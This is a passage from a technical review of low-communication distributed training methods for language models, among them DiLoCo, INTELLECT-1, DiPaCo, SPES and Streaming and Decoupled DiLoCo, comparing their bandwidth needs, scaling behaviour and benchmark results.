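Adding replicas, by contrast, helped little beyond eight. Perplexity fell from 16.23 with one replica to 15.02 with eight, but only to 14.96 with 64. Each replica processed its own text for the same number of steps, so 64 replicas used eight times as much computation as eight.

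The other tests dealt with conditions that a run over the internet might face:

- **No starting checkpoint.** Replicas that used DiLoCo from the very beginning, with random weights, ended up only about 0.1 worse in perplexity.
- **Unequal data.** In the main experiment, each replica trained on a different cluster of similar documents. When the team divided the text at random instead, perplexity was 15.08, almost the same.
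- **Lost updates.** The team randomly discarded some of the pseudo-gradients, and any replica whose update was lost carried on from its own weights. Losing half of all updates raised perplexity by only 2.1%, even when the replicas had different kinds of text.
- **Changing numbers of replicas.** Going from four replicas to eight halfway through worked about as well as going from eight to four. The total amount of computation mattered much more than when it was available.

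These results are encouraging for networks of unreliable machines, but the largest model had only 400 million parameters and the team simulated the failures. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann released an open-source version of the method in *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) and used it to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters on machines on different continents, synchronising every 500 steps. They found that sending pseudo-gradients in 16 bits instead of 32 had no noticeable effect on quality. They thought DiLoCo still needed work before it would be effective with larger batches and more local steps.

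### Scaling laws and the cost of more replicas

The 2023 comparison may have made DiLoCo look better than it is. The synchronous run had to use a batch eight times larger to match DiLoCo's computation and training time, and Charles and colleagues later found that ordinary data-parallel training gets worse quickly as batches grow. In their own comparison, they gave both methods the same total amount of text and let each use its best batch size. Eight replicas there split one batch, so adding replicas doesn't add computation.

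"Scaling Laws for DiLoCo" tested the method with one, two, four and eight replicas, synchronising every 30 steps. The models came in seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers searched for the best learning rates and batch size in each case, then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss and the best settings for larger models. They used the predicted settings to train models with 4 and 10 billion parameters on up to four replicas.

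The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of data-parallel training for most of these sizes:

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
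| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

DiLoCo with one replica saves no communication, because there are no other replicas to synchronise with. The replica applies the outer optimiser to its own progress every 30 steps. This still beat ordinary training at every model size tested, so the outer optimiser seems to have a benefit besides reducing communication.

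Using more replicas raised the loss, but this penalty shrank as models grew. With eight replicas, it fell from 3.9% for the smallest model to 1.1% for the one with 2.4 billion parameters. It's less clear whether the penalty keeps shrinking in larger models. With four replicas, it was slightly larger at 10 billion parameters than at 4 billion, possibly because the team predicted the settings for these two sizes instead of searching for them. The evidence for a shrinking penalty therefore comes mostly from models below 3 billion parameters.

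Small differences in loss can represent a lot of computation. According to Charles and colleagues' scaling law for data-parallel training, doubling compute lowers the loss by only about 3%. By that measure, the eight-replica penalty was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 2.2 for the smallest model and 1.25 for the model with 2.4 billion parameters. A data centre could also use the outer optimiser, and compared with one-replica DiLoCo, the larger model's factor rises to about 1.35. Epoch AI estimates that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in compute, which is within this range.

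Charles and colleagues also varied the number of steps between synchronisations and found that longer gaps raised the loss, but less for larger models. The best outer learning rate depended on the number of replicas and the length of the gap but hardly at all on model size, so developers can tune it on small models with little compute. The pattern also held when the team trained on up to 16 times as much text per parameter, using up to four replicas. This matters because developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

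They also simulated how much bandwidth DiLoCo would need. For chips to spend half their time computing, data-parallel training of a 10-billion-parameter model required about 105 gigabits per second between sites. DiLoCo required 1.4 with 100 steps between synchronisations and 0.5 with 300. With 300 steps, DeepSeek-V3 required 1.7 gigabits per second, nearly 30 times a typical home upload speed. The simulation assumes fast sites that finish a DeepSeek-V3 step in 20 seconds. Slower sites would need less bandwidth, but training would take longer.

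Later experiments tested far more replicas. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 replicas, synchronising every 30 steps. They report that as the number of replicas grows, DiLoCo falls further behind data-parallel training that uses the same amount of computation. Part of the problem may be that the replicas shared a batch of about 524,000 tokens, so each of 128 replicas processed only two sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. A larger model would normally use a larger batch, so the gap may widen more slowly for large models.

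Horoi and colleagues compare DiLoCo's averaging step to model merging, which combines separately fine-tuned models into one. Merging tends to work less well with more models or longer fine-tuning, because the models' changes interfere with one another. To address this, they propose IsoLoCo, which treats each layer's combined update as a matrix, splits it into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, so that a few directions don't dominate. IsoLoCo outperformed DiLoCo, and the gap widened with more replicas.

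Another approach, MuLoCo, replaces AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that similarly evens out each replica's own updates across directions. With 32 or more replicas, combining IsoLoCo with Muon gave the lowest loss of all the methods tested. The increase in loss from adding replicas therefore depends partly on the choice of optimisers, and researchers may be able to reduce it further.

### INTELLECT-1

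The first large test of DiLoCo over the internet was INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained with several partners between 10 October and 22 November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. Thirty contributors supplied computing power in five countries on three continents. The run began with four nodes and grew to as many as 14, each with eight H100s (a powerful data-centre GPU), or 112 GPUs in total.

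Each node held one full replica, divided among its eight GPUs. The nodes synchronised every 100 steps, a cautious choice compared with the 500 in the original DiLoCo experiments. They sent their pseudo-gradients in 8 bits. Synchronising 100 times less often, with numbers a quarter the size, cut traffic 400-fold compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step, or 200-fold compared with 16-bit gradients. The 2,000-fold reduction also mentioned in the report would require 500 steps between synchronisations.

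To limit rounding error, the nodes compressed numbers to 8 bits only for sending and added them up in 32 bits. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that rounding a pseudo-gradient is also safer than rounding the weights, because the error affects only the latest change to the model.

A round of 100 steps took about 38 minutes of computing. The time needed to synchronise depended on where the nodes were:

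| Location of nodes | Median time to synchronise | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

With 14 nodes, an all-reduce requires each node to send about 150 gigabits. Doing this in 469 seconds implies an average speed of about 320 megabits per second, less than the maximum bandwidth the team reports between nodes, which ranged from 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. They found that the private network connecting the nodes had become a bottleneck, especially between continents. Connections also slowed down unpredictably, so a program kept measuring them and rearranged the ring to avoid the slowest links.

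At a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, the same exchange would take over 40 minutes, slightly longer than the computing. But latency hardly matters when nodes synchronise this rarely, since even a 20-second delay would add less than 1% to each round.

The 83% figure takes into account only the time lost to synchronising. At 46 minutes each, the run's roughly 930 rounds would have taken about 30 days, but training lasted 42. Some of the extra 12 days or so probably went on adding nodes and recovering from failures. Whenever a node joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model. Jaghouar and colleagues had tried letting training continue during the download, but they saw small spikes in the new nodes' loss and chose the safer option of pausing.

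Individual nodes could leave without much disruption to the run. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any node that had sent none for six seconds. But losing four of 12 nodes at once affected training, and the team went back to a saved checkpoint.

It's harder to judge whether DiLoCo reduced the quality of the model, because nobody trained the same model on the same data in a data centre. Jaghouar and colleagues compared it with older models trained on similar amounts of text, including two of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained on 1 trillion tokens:

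| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 50.4% | 78.2% | 9.7% |
| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) | 37.5% | 52.1% | 72.3% | 8.1% |
| LLaMA-13B | 46.9% | 56.1% | 81.1% | not compared here |

INTELLECT-1 falls between the two LLaMA models on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, as its size would suggest. It does worse than both on HellaSwag, and worse than the smaller one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Differences in training data could explain much of this. The MMLU score is higher than the 32.7% that Lidin and colleagues report for the same model, probably because the two teams ran the test differently.

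Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time. This suggests that DiLoCo did not waste most of the computation, but the comparison is too rough to detect a loss of 10% or 20%.

### Does DiLoCo harm later training?

After pretraining, the long first stage on general text, developers usually use shorter stages to teach the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Most studies of DiLoCo stop after pretraining, but Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) also studied the later stages in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* and found a serious problem.

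The study used nanochat, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's small open-source project that covers every stage of building a chatbot. It trained a model of about 550 million parameters on eight GPUs, each acting as one replica. The replicas synchronised every 100 steps in pretraining and every 30 steps in the later stages. The study compared using DiLoCo in every stage with fully synchronous training and with a hybrid that used DiLoCo only for pretraining.

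After pretraining, the DiLoCo model was somewhat worse, scoring 0.179 on a combined set of benchmarks against 0.207 for the synchronous model. After the later stages, the gap was much wider:

| Training method | ARC-Easy | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous throughout | 43.6% | 33.0% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| DiLoCo throughout | 24.0% | 24.7% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| DiLoCo, then synchronous | 24.7% | 24.5% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

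Both models pretrained with DiLoCo did no better than guessing on ARC-Easy and MMLU, and returning to synchronous training did not help. Acker and colleagues suggest that the replicas' internal representations drift apart during local training, and that averaging the replicas causes damage that later training can't repair.

The experiment doesn't establish that this is true of DiLoCo in general. If it were, the method would be much less valuable. Acker and colleagues report a pretraining loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than with synchronous training and say that their findings agree with earlier work. However, Charles and colleagues measured a difference of only 0.045 for a model of the same size with eight replicas. Charles and colleagues synchronised every 30 steps instead of every 100, but their tests of longer intervals give little reason to expect a discrepancy this large. The nanochat version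 may have been poorly tuned or contained a mistake.

A worse pretrained model could also explain the later results, without any damage specific to DiLoCo. A small model has to reach a certain level before it can learn to answer multiple-choice questions, and a somewhat weaker one may never reach it. One could check this by stopping a synchronous run early, when its loss matched the DiLoCo model's, and putting both models through the same later stages.

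Other results show no such harm. Further training after pretraining raised INTELLECT-1's scores from 37.5% to 49.9% on MMLU and from 8.1% to 38.6% on GSM8K. This training used outputs from a much stronger model, Llama 3.1 405B, but a badly damaged model would probably not have improved this much. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tests a variant in which replicas don't have to wait for one another. With eight replicas, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters matched the benchmark scores of data-parallel training.

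Together, these results make it unlikely that DiLoCo always ruins a model for later training. They don't rule out a smaller effect, since, unlike the nanochat experiment, neither directly compares DiLoCo and synchronous models through the same later stages.

### Conditions that DiLoCo relies on

Like ordinary data parallelism, DiLoCo requires every node to hold the whole model, and the outer optimiser adds to the memory needed. INTELLECT-1's nodes kept the outer momentum, the pseudo-gradient and an extra copy of the weights in system memory. At 32 bits per number, these take up 120 GB for a 10-billion-parameter model, on top of the roughly 160 GB needed for normal training.

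The method also works best with few replicas. INTELLECT-1 had 112 GPUs but never more than 14 replicas, because each group of eight GPUs shared one. A data-centre operator can keep the number of replicas low by making each node larger. Volunteers with one graphics card each can't do this unless they split each replica across several volunteers' machines, which brings back the need for frequent communication. Forecasts for thousands of replicas go far beyond what anyone has measured. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), for example, relies on experiments with at most 16 replicas.

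Basic DiLoCo also assumes that nodes work at similar speeds, because fast nodes still have to wait for slow ones at the end of each round. Newer variants relax this assumption.

DiLoCo assumes that participants are honest. The outer step averages all the pseudo-gradients it receives, so in a group of 14, a single node sending a pseudo-gradient 100 times too large would shift the average by about seven times the size of a normal update. Momentum would prolong the damage, with about 35% of the bad update remaining in the momentum term ten rounds later. The safeguards that Jaghouar and colleagues describe handle nodes that crash or leave, but wouldn't stop a node that stayed connected and sent false updates.

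## DiPaCo and models built from separately trained paths

DiLoCo makes nodes communicate less often, but every node must still hold the whole model, and in the original experiments using more than eight replicas improved the model very little. The same Google DeepMind team tackled both problems in *DiPaCo* (Distributed Path Composition). Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2024) build a model from interchangeable modules, and each node trains only one path through them.

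### Modules and paths

DiPaCo divides a transformer's stack of layers into levels, each made of several consecutive layers. It keeps several versions of each level, called modules. A path combines one module from each level into a complete language model that can run on its own.

Suppose there are two levels with three modules each, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and each module has 50 million parameters. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 paths, one for each node:

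| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | node 1 | node 2 | node 3 |
| **A2** | node 4 | node 5 | node 6 |
| **A3** | node 7 | node 8 | node 9 |

The whole model has 300 million parameters, but each node holds only two modules, or 100 million parameters. Node 5 shares module A2 with nodes 4 and 6, and module B2 with nodes 2 and 8.

The difference grows with the number of modules. The main experiment used two levels of 16 modules, giving 256 paths. Each path had 150 million parameters, so the 32 modules together had about 2.4 billion. Three levels of 32 modules would give 32,768 paths, and each node would still hold only three modules. Few people could find that many machines, so Douillard and colleagues suggest training a different sample of paths in each round.

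Small paths would suit home computers. At 16 bytes per parameter, a path of 150 million parameters needs 2.4 GB of memory, not counting activations. Synchronising it in 32-bit precision over a 60 megabit-per-second connection would take less than three minutes.

### Sorting the documents in advance

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model picks experts separately for every token, at every layer that has them. If the experts sit on different machines, each machine has to send data to the right experts and get the results back. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, describes how this traffic slows training as it grows. DiPaCo avoids it by choosing one path for a whole sequence of text before the node trains on it. The sorting works as follows:

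1. The developers train an ordinary model the size of one path. In the main experiment this took 24,000 steps, and every path started from the result.
2. This model turns the first 32 tokens of each sequence into a list of numbers. A clustering method, k-means, groups sequences with similar lists, with one group per path.
3. The paths train on these groups for a while.
4. Every path then tries to predict a reserved sample of documents (0.5% of the data), and the developers label each document with the path that did best.
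5. A simple classifier learns to predict this label from the first 32 tokens. The developers use it to sort all the data again, and training continues on the new groups.

The second sorting improved results. In a short test with 64 paths, perplexity was 17.2 with plain clustering, 16.8 with a refined version and 16.5 with the classifier. Repeating the procedure helped much less. With 16 paths that shared no modules, the first re-sorting lowered perplexity from 14.0 to 13.38, and two more rounds lowered it only to 13.25. Scoring documents with every path also takes a lot of compute when there are many paths, and Douillard and colleagues say that it can't scale to large numbers of them.

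### Training and using the paths

Each node trains its path on its own documents, typically for a hundred steps or more, and the nodes then apply DiLoCo to each module separately. In the example above, the update for A2 averages the pseudo-gradients from nodes 4, 5 and 6, giving more weight to nodes with more text. Different servers can update different modules, so nobody has to assemble the whole model in one place.

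The paths don't all have to train at the same time. In Google's system, each free machine took the next path from a queue, and if that machine failed, another took over its path. The team often had fewer machines than paths, so it trained the paths in turns. This would be useful for volunteers whose computers join and leave, but the experiments ran on Google's own infrastructure, with a shared file system and a central scheduler.

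When someone uses the finished model, the classifier reads the first 32 tokens and picks a path, which makes all the predictions. The other 255 paths can be on other machines, because only text has to travel between the classifier and the paths.

### 256 small paths against one larger model

The main experiment compared the 256 paths with a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters. Both trained on C4 for 88,000 steps, using batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with a separate batch for each path. DiPaCo took 45% less wall-clock time, because each path is smaller than the dense model and so takes less time per step, and the paths can train in parallel.

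| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Dense, 1.3 billion parameters | 11.41 |
| DiPaCo, one path per sequence | 12.39 |
| The same, with early stopping | 12.22 |
| New choice of path every 128 tokens | 11.48 |
| New choice every 64 tokens | 11.38 |
| New choice every 16 tokens | 11.26 |

Early stopping here means keeping the version of each path that did best on a few reserved documents. Even with early stopping, DiPaCo did clearly worse than the dense model when it used one path per sequence. It matched the dense model only when it could change paths every 64 tokens.

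DiPaCo also used far more computation than the dense model. The dense model processed about 46 billion tokens, or 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual formula. After the 24,000 shared steps, each of DiPaCo's 256 paths processed about 34 billion tokens. That is 8.6 trillion tokens in total and about 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP, 21 times as much as the dense model. DiPaCo also used about 18 times as many chip-hours, because each path used an eighth as many chips as the dense model, so 256 paths used 32 times as many for 55% of the time.

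At 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation could have trained a dense model with about 8 billion parameters, which would almost certainly have beaten both. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that DiPaCo is much less efficient than a well-sized dense model and say they made no effort to improve this. They assume that computing power is plentiful, bandwidth is scarce and no single site can hold the full model. Those assumptions might fit a company with idle chips in many places, but they fit volunteers less well if the volunteers' main problem is a shortage of computing power.

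### What separate paths gain and lose

DiPaCo makes much better use of additional nodes than DiLoCo does. The team compared the two with a third arrangement, in which the paths share no modules and never communicate:

| Method | Perplexity, 8 nodes | Perplexity, 64 nodes | Total parameters, 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 15.02 | 14.96 | 150 million |
| DiPaCo | 14.86 | 13.37 | 1.2 billion |
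| DiPaCo, some modules unshared | not reported | 12.70 | 5.3 billion |
| Independent paths | 14.62 | 12.76 | 9.6 billion |

DiLoCo averages all 64 replicas into one model of 150 million parameters, which is too small to benefit from so much extra training. In DiPaCo, adding nodes also makes the model larger.

More surprisingly, independent paths beat ordinary DiPaCo at both sizes. With 64 nodes, only the version of DiPaCo with some unshared modules did better, and the difference was small.

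Independent paths did worse when there were too many of them, because each one saw too little text. After 10,000 steps, 16 independent paths reached a perplexity of 13.9, but 256 reached only 14.2. The 256 paths had begun to overfit, learning the peculiarities of their own documents at the expense of language in general. Early stopping and assigning each document to two paths improved their perplexity to 13.6, but they still overfitted later. The 256 paths with shared modules did not overfit, provided that each document again went to two paths. Sharing lets a path learn indirectly from documents it never processes, because other paths train the same modules on them.

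Specialisation causes a different problem when the model is in use. A path chosen from the first 32 tokens of a document may suit the opening but be poor at what follows. This probably explains why the first extra choices of path helped so much. Choosing every 128 tokens lowered perplexity by 0.74, while choosing every 16 lowered it by only another 0.22.

These extra choices need a second router, which the team made by fine-tuning another copy of the 150-million-parameter model. This router reads each chunk of text and picks the path for the next one. During text generation, a newly chosen path has to process everything written so far, because the stored intermediate results come from the old path. DiPaCo can therefore run on a single small path or match the dense model, but it hasn't done both at once.

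Infrequent synchronisation does not seem to have caused any of this. When the team synchronised at every step, perplexity was 0.3 worse with four paths, 0.6 worse with 16 and only 0.1 better with 64.

The evidence for DiPaCo is still thin. Import AI (2024), a newsletter by Jack Clark, described it as working "at small scale". The team used one data set and measured only perplexity, so the results don't show how well paths handle tasks that combine several subjects. The team also tested only one size of path and did not study how performance changes with path size. This matters for volunteers because, at 16 bytes per parameter, a home graphics card with 24 GB could train a path of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether thousands of such paths could match one model with hundreds of billions.

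### Placing experts on different nodes

Other researchers have kept the ordinary mixture-of-experts design and put different experts on different machines. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) designed Learning@home, a system for volunteers, in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*. Each volunteer's computer stores a few experts and lists them in a directory spread across the participants. To process a batch, a computer chooses the most suitable experts at each layer, finds their addresses in the directory, sends them the activations and averages their outputs. If an expert doesn't respond, the computer leaves it out of the average. Each computer works on many batches at once so that delays don't leave its GPU idle.

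This design tolerates latency well. Training speed hardly changed with simulated delays of up to nearly 200 milliseconds, and finding four experts in a directory of 10,000 nodes took about 0.8 seconds. Ryabinin and Gusev trained small models to recognise handwritten digits and to predict text from WikiText-2, a small data set. The models still learned when delays averaged one second and a tenth of requests failed.

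Bandwidth is a bigger problem, since activations have to cross the network for every batch. The speed tests used connections of 100 to 200 megabits per second, well above a typical home upload speed. In DiPaCo, activations never leave the node, because each node has a full path.

*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced SPES (Sparse Expert Synchronization), which also keeps activations local but needs extra memory because every node stores the weights of all the experts. Each node trains only its own few experts, along with the parts of the model that every token uses. After 50 or 100 steps, the nodes average these shared parts and copy each expert from the node that trained it.

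A node therefore needs gradients and optimiser records only for what it trains. For a model with 2 billion parameters on 16 nodes, this reduced memory per node from DiLoCo's 55 GB to 35 GB and total traffic by a third. But each node still has to store all the weights, so by Zhang and colleagues' formula memory can fall to a quarter of DiLoCo's at best. It also has to download every expert, so total traffic can't fall by more than half.

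Training suffers too, because an expert learns nothing from tokens that other nodes send through their frozen copies of it. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues regularly nudge each expert towards the four most similar ones early in training. This raised the average benchmark score of a 1-billion-parameter model from 48.99% to 50.95%, compared with 50.02% for centralised training and 49.79% for DiLoCo. These differences are too small to show that SPES is better. Scores fell when the nodes synchronised every 200 or 400 steps, and fell from 50.6% to 49.5% when the team used eight nodes instead of two.

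| System | What a node stores | What crosses the network |
|---|---|---|
| DiPaCo | One path | Module updates, after many steps |
| Learning@home | A few experts | Activations, for every batch |
| SPES | All weights, plus training records for its own experts | Its own updates out and the whole model in, after many steps |

### The largest runs so far

SPES has the largest models of these systems. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 500 billion tokens. It did about as well as comparable models on common-sense tests but scored 24.9% on MMLU, no better than guessing. A 9-billion-parameter version scored 63.7%, but the team built it from copies of Qwen3-1.7B, an already trained model that scored 62.6% by their figures. The paper describes its 16-GPU run as training over the internet, although the machines had 17-gigabit connections, nearly 300 times as fast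 as a typical home upload.

The 9-billion-parameter model uses about 3 billion parameters per token and was trained on 400 billion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is close to DiPaCo's training compute and about an eighth of INTELLECT-1's.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a case of training a much larger model from separate paths or from experts spread across the internet. Epoch AI looked at more than 100 papers for its December 2025 review, and none of the largest runs it names works this way. It mentions Learning@home and SPES only as experiments. Google's researchers had not moved on to a large version by January 2025 either. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), they still only "hope to see" the training of many small, loosely connected models around the world.

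## Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data that nodes exchange, but not how much they exchange at one time. After hundreds of steps without communicating, every node sends an update as large as the model, and training stops until the nodes have combined these updates. A connection can therefore delay a run even if it is idle for most of it. The nodes also have to wait for the slowest one at the end of every round.

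Google researchers published Streaming DiLoCo in January 2025 to reduce DiLoCo's bursts of traffic, and Decoupled DiLoCo in April 2026 to reduce the time spent waiting for slow or broken machines. Both keep DiLoCo's two optimisers but change how and when machines send updates.

### Sending the model in fragments

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, the nodes divide the model into fragments of three transformer layers each and synchronise one fragment at a time. Suppose a model has two fragments and H is 100. The nodes synchronise the first fragment after steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second after steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between synchronisations, so total traffic stays the same, but each burst of traffic is half as large. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so each burst is one eighth as large.

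In Streaming DiLoCo, all the layers keep training between synchronisations. A similar method, FedPart, freezes every layer except those that the nodes will synchronise next. When the Google team tried freezing layers this way in a model with 500 million parameters, the loss was 20% higher.

The nodes also continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined update arrives, each node applies it to the fragment and mixes the result with its own current version, which keeps some of what it has learned in the meantime. The update is slightly out of date by then, but in tests on the same 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The team recommends a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays hardly keep the chips any busier. The main experiments used a delay of one step.

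Finally, the nodes send each entry of the pseudo-gradient in 4 bits. One bit gives the sign and the other three give an exponent, so each entry becomes one of a few powers of two, with a plus or minus sign. As in INTELLECT-1, the nodes add up the entries in 32 bits. The team found no loss of quality from this compression. Leaving out some entries instead, either at random or by size, gave worse results.

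### What streaming saves

The most realistic test used a model with 1 billion parameters and up to 250 billion tokens of text, with 100 steps between synchronisations. After 250 billion tokens, the results were:

| | Data-parallel | Streaming DiLoCo, 2 replicas | Streaming DiLoCo, 4 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged | 4,418 TB | 11 TB | 5.5 TB |
| Loss | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.47 |
| HellaSwag | 53.9% | 54.2% | 52.2% |
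| PIQA | 70.5% | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 44.2% | 41.9% | 42.5% |

With two replicas, Streaming DiLoCo matched data-parallel training on loss while exchanging 400 times less data. This is the expected saving from synchronising 100 times less often and sending 4 bits per value instead of 16. The four-replica version did slightly worse, though it also used a batch twice as large and took half as many steps. The largest model in the study, with 4 billion parameters and two replicas, reached a loss of 2.26, against 2.25 for data-parallel training.

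The team used a simulation to estimate how much bandwidth each method needs between sites. The table shows the speeds, in gigabits per second, at which chips would spend 95% of their time computing:

| Method | 10 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 268 | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 34 | 49 |
| With fragments | 13 | 11 |
| With fragments and overlap | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit updates | 1.4 | 1.1 |

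With all three changes, the larger model needs slightly less bandwidth than the smaller one because it has more time to send data in the background. The simulation assumes that a step takes 4.9 seconds for the larger model and 0.8 seconds for the smaller one. With enough extra chips to shorten the steps, the larger model would need more bandwidth.

With these savings, a home connection could upload fast enough for a run like INTELLECT-1, but few homes have a node with eight H100s. INTELLECT-1 took about 38 minutes to compute 100 steps. With 14 nodes and 4-bit numbers throughout, each node would have to send about 74 gigabits in that time, which takes 21 minutes at 60 megabits per second. If the nodes split the model into 16 fragments, each fragment would arrive three or four steps late, within the recommended limit.

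Streaming also reduces the extra memory that DiLoCo needs on the chips. The second copy of the weights and the outer momentum add two thirds to the memory used for the weights and Adam's averages. In Streaming DiLoCo, a chip has to hold these extra numbers only for the fragment it is synchronising, and the rest can stay in the computer's ordinary memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the extra memory on the chips falls to about 2%.

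### How Decoupled DiLoCo avoids waiting

Streaming DiLoCo can hide a delay of a few steps, but all the nodes still have to take part in every synchronisation. If one of them fails, the others soon have to stop. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes this requirement by having a central program, the syncer, collect and combine the updates. The groups of chips that do the training are called learners, and each holds a full replica of the model. Training works as follows:

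1. Each learner trains continuously on its own data. After every step, it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for reports from a minimum number of learners, the quorum. It then waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that more learners can join.
3. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and leaves out the others.
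4. It combines their changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, and applies the outer optimiser.
5. It sends the new fragment to the learners, which replace their own version with it and carry on training.

In the experiments, the team divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronised each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step. The quorum was usually a single learner, so training could continue as long as any learner was working.

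The grace window uses time that would otherwise go to waste. An update may arrive two steps late without delaying anyone, so the time available is:

**slack = 2 × time per step − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)**

If a step takes 10 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 3 seconds, and synchronisation takes 7 seconds, the slack is 10 seconds. The syncer can use part of this time to wait for more learners without delaying the others.

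The weighting takes into account both the amount of text a learner has processed and the size of its batches:

**weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)**

Suppose learner A has taken 24 steps with a million tokens each. Learner B runs at half the speed and has taken 12 steps of the same size. Learner C has lost half its chips, so it has taken 24 steps with half a million tokens each. B counts half as much as A, and C counts a quarter as much. C counts less than B, even though both have processed the same amount of text, because its smaller batches give less reliable gradients.

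The learners' pseudo-gradients point in nearly unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out when the syncer averages them, and the average of 16 is only about a quarter as long as each one. For most of the model, the syncer therefore averages the directions and lengths separately to keep the update from shrinking. In a test with 16 learners, this raised the average score from 52.7% to 54.5% on text benchmarks and from 28.2% to 33.6% on tests with images.

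A learner that returns after a short interruption continues from its old weights, and the syncer updates them one fragment at a time. After a longer absence, the learner copies the weights and optimiser records from another learner, which keeps training during the transfer.

### Training through simulated failures

The main tests combined simulated failures with real training. The team assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, a rate it calls "aggressive", and generated failure schedules for clusters of up to 2.4 million chips. With 1.2 million chips, one fails roughly every 26 seconds. The team then trained real models on far fewer chips, on the order of a thousand, and reduced the batch size whenever the schedule removed part of the simulated cluster.

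The team used these schedules to calculate goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training steps. They compared Decoupled DiLoCo with "elastic" data-parallel training, which drops the affected group of chips after a failure and continues with the rest. Resizing the cluster this way takes tens of seconds, during which all the chips wait, whereas in Decoupled DiLoCo only the affected learner waits.

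The results for a model with 5 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens were:

| | Data-parallel, no failures | Data-parallel, 1.2 million chips | Decoupled, no failures | Decoupled, 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput (simulated) | 100% | 58% | 100% | 88% |
| Text benchmarks | 70.1% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Image benchmarks | 58.7% | 59.4% | 58.8% | 58.6% |

The version with eight learners would therefore get about 1.5 times as much useful work from the same chips, and the model it trained was about as good. The advantage depends heavily on cluster size. With 150,000 chips, the simulated goodput was 98% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 88% for data-parallel training. The team's rule of thumb is that a system with eight learners handles failures about as well as a single group with an eighth as many chips.

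*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, gives a more dramatic comparison of 88% with 27%. The 27% figure is for data-parallel training without elasticity, so it can't continue with fewer chips after a failure. Since Google already has elastic training, 58% is the fairer baseline.

### Model quality

The largest models with published benchmark comparisons have 9 billion parameters. The team trained three sizes without simulated failures, using eight learners for Decoupled DiLoCo:

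| Parameters | Tokens | Text: data-parallel | Text: decoupled | Images: data-parallel | Images: decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1% | 54.4% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 55.3% |

Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly behind on the image benchmarks at all three sizes. The gap may close with longer training, since the 2-billion-parameter model scored higher on both text and images after 1.3 trillion tokens. However, using more learners may reduce image performance. In a short test with the same model, going from eight learners to 16 lowered the image score from 37.6% to 33.6% and left the text score unchanged.

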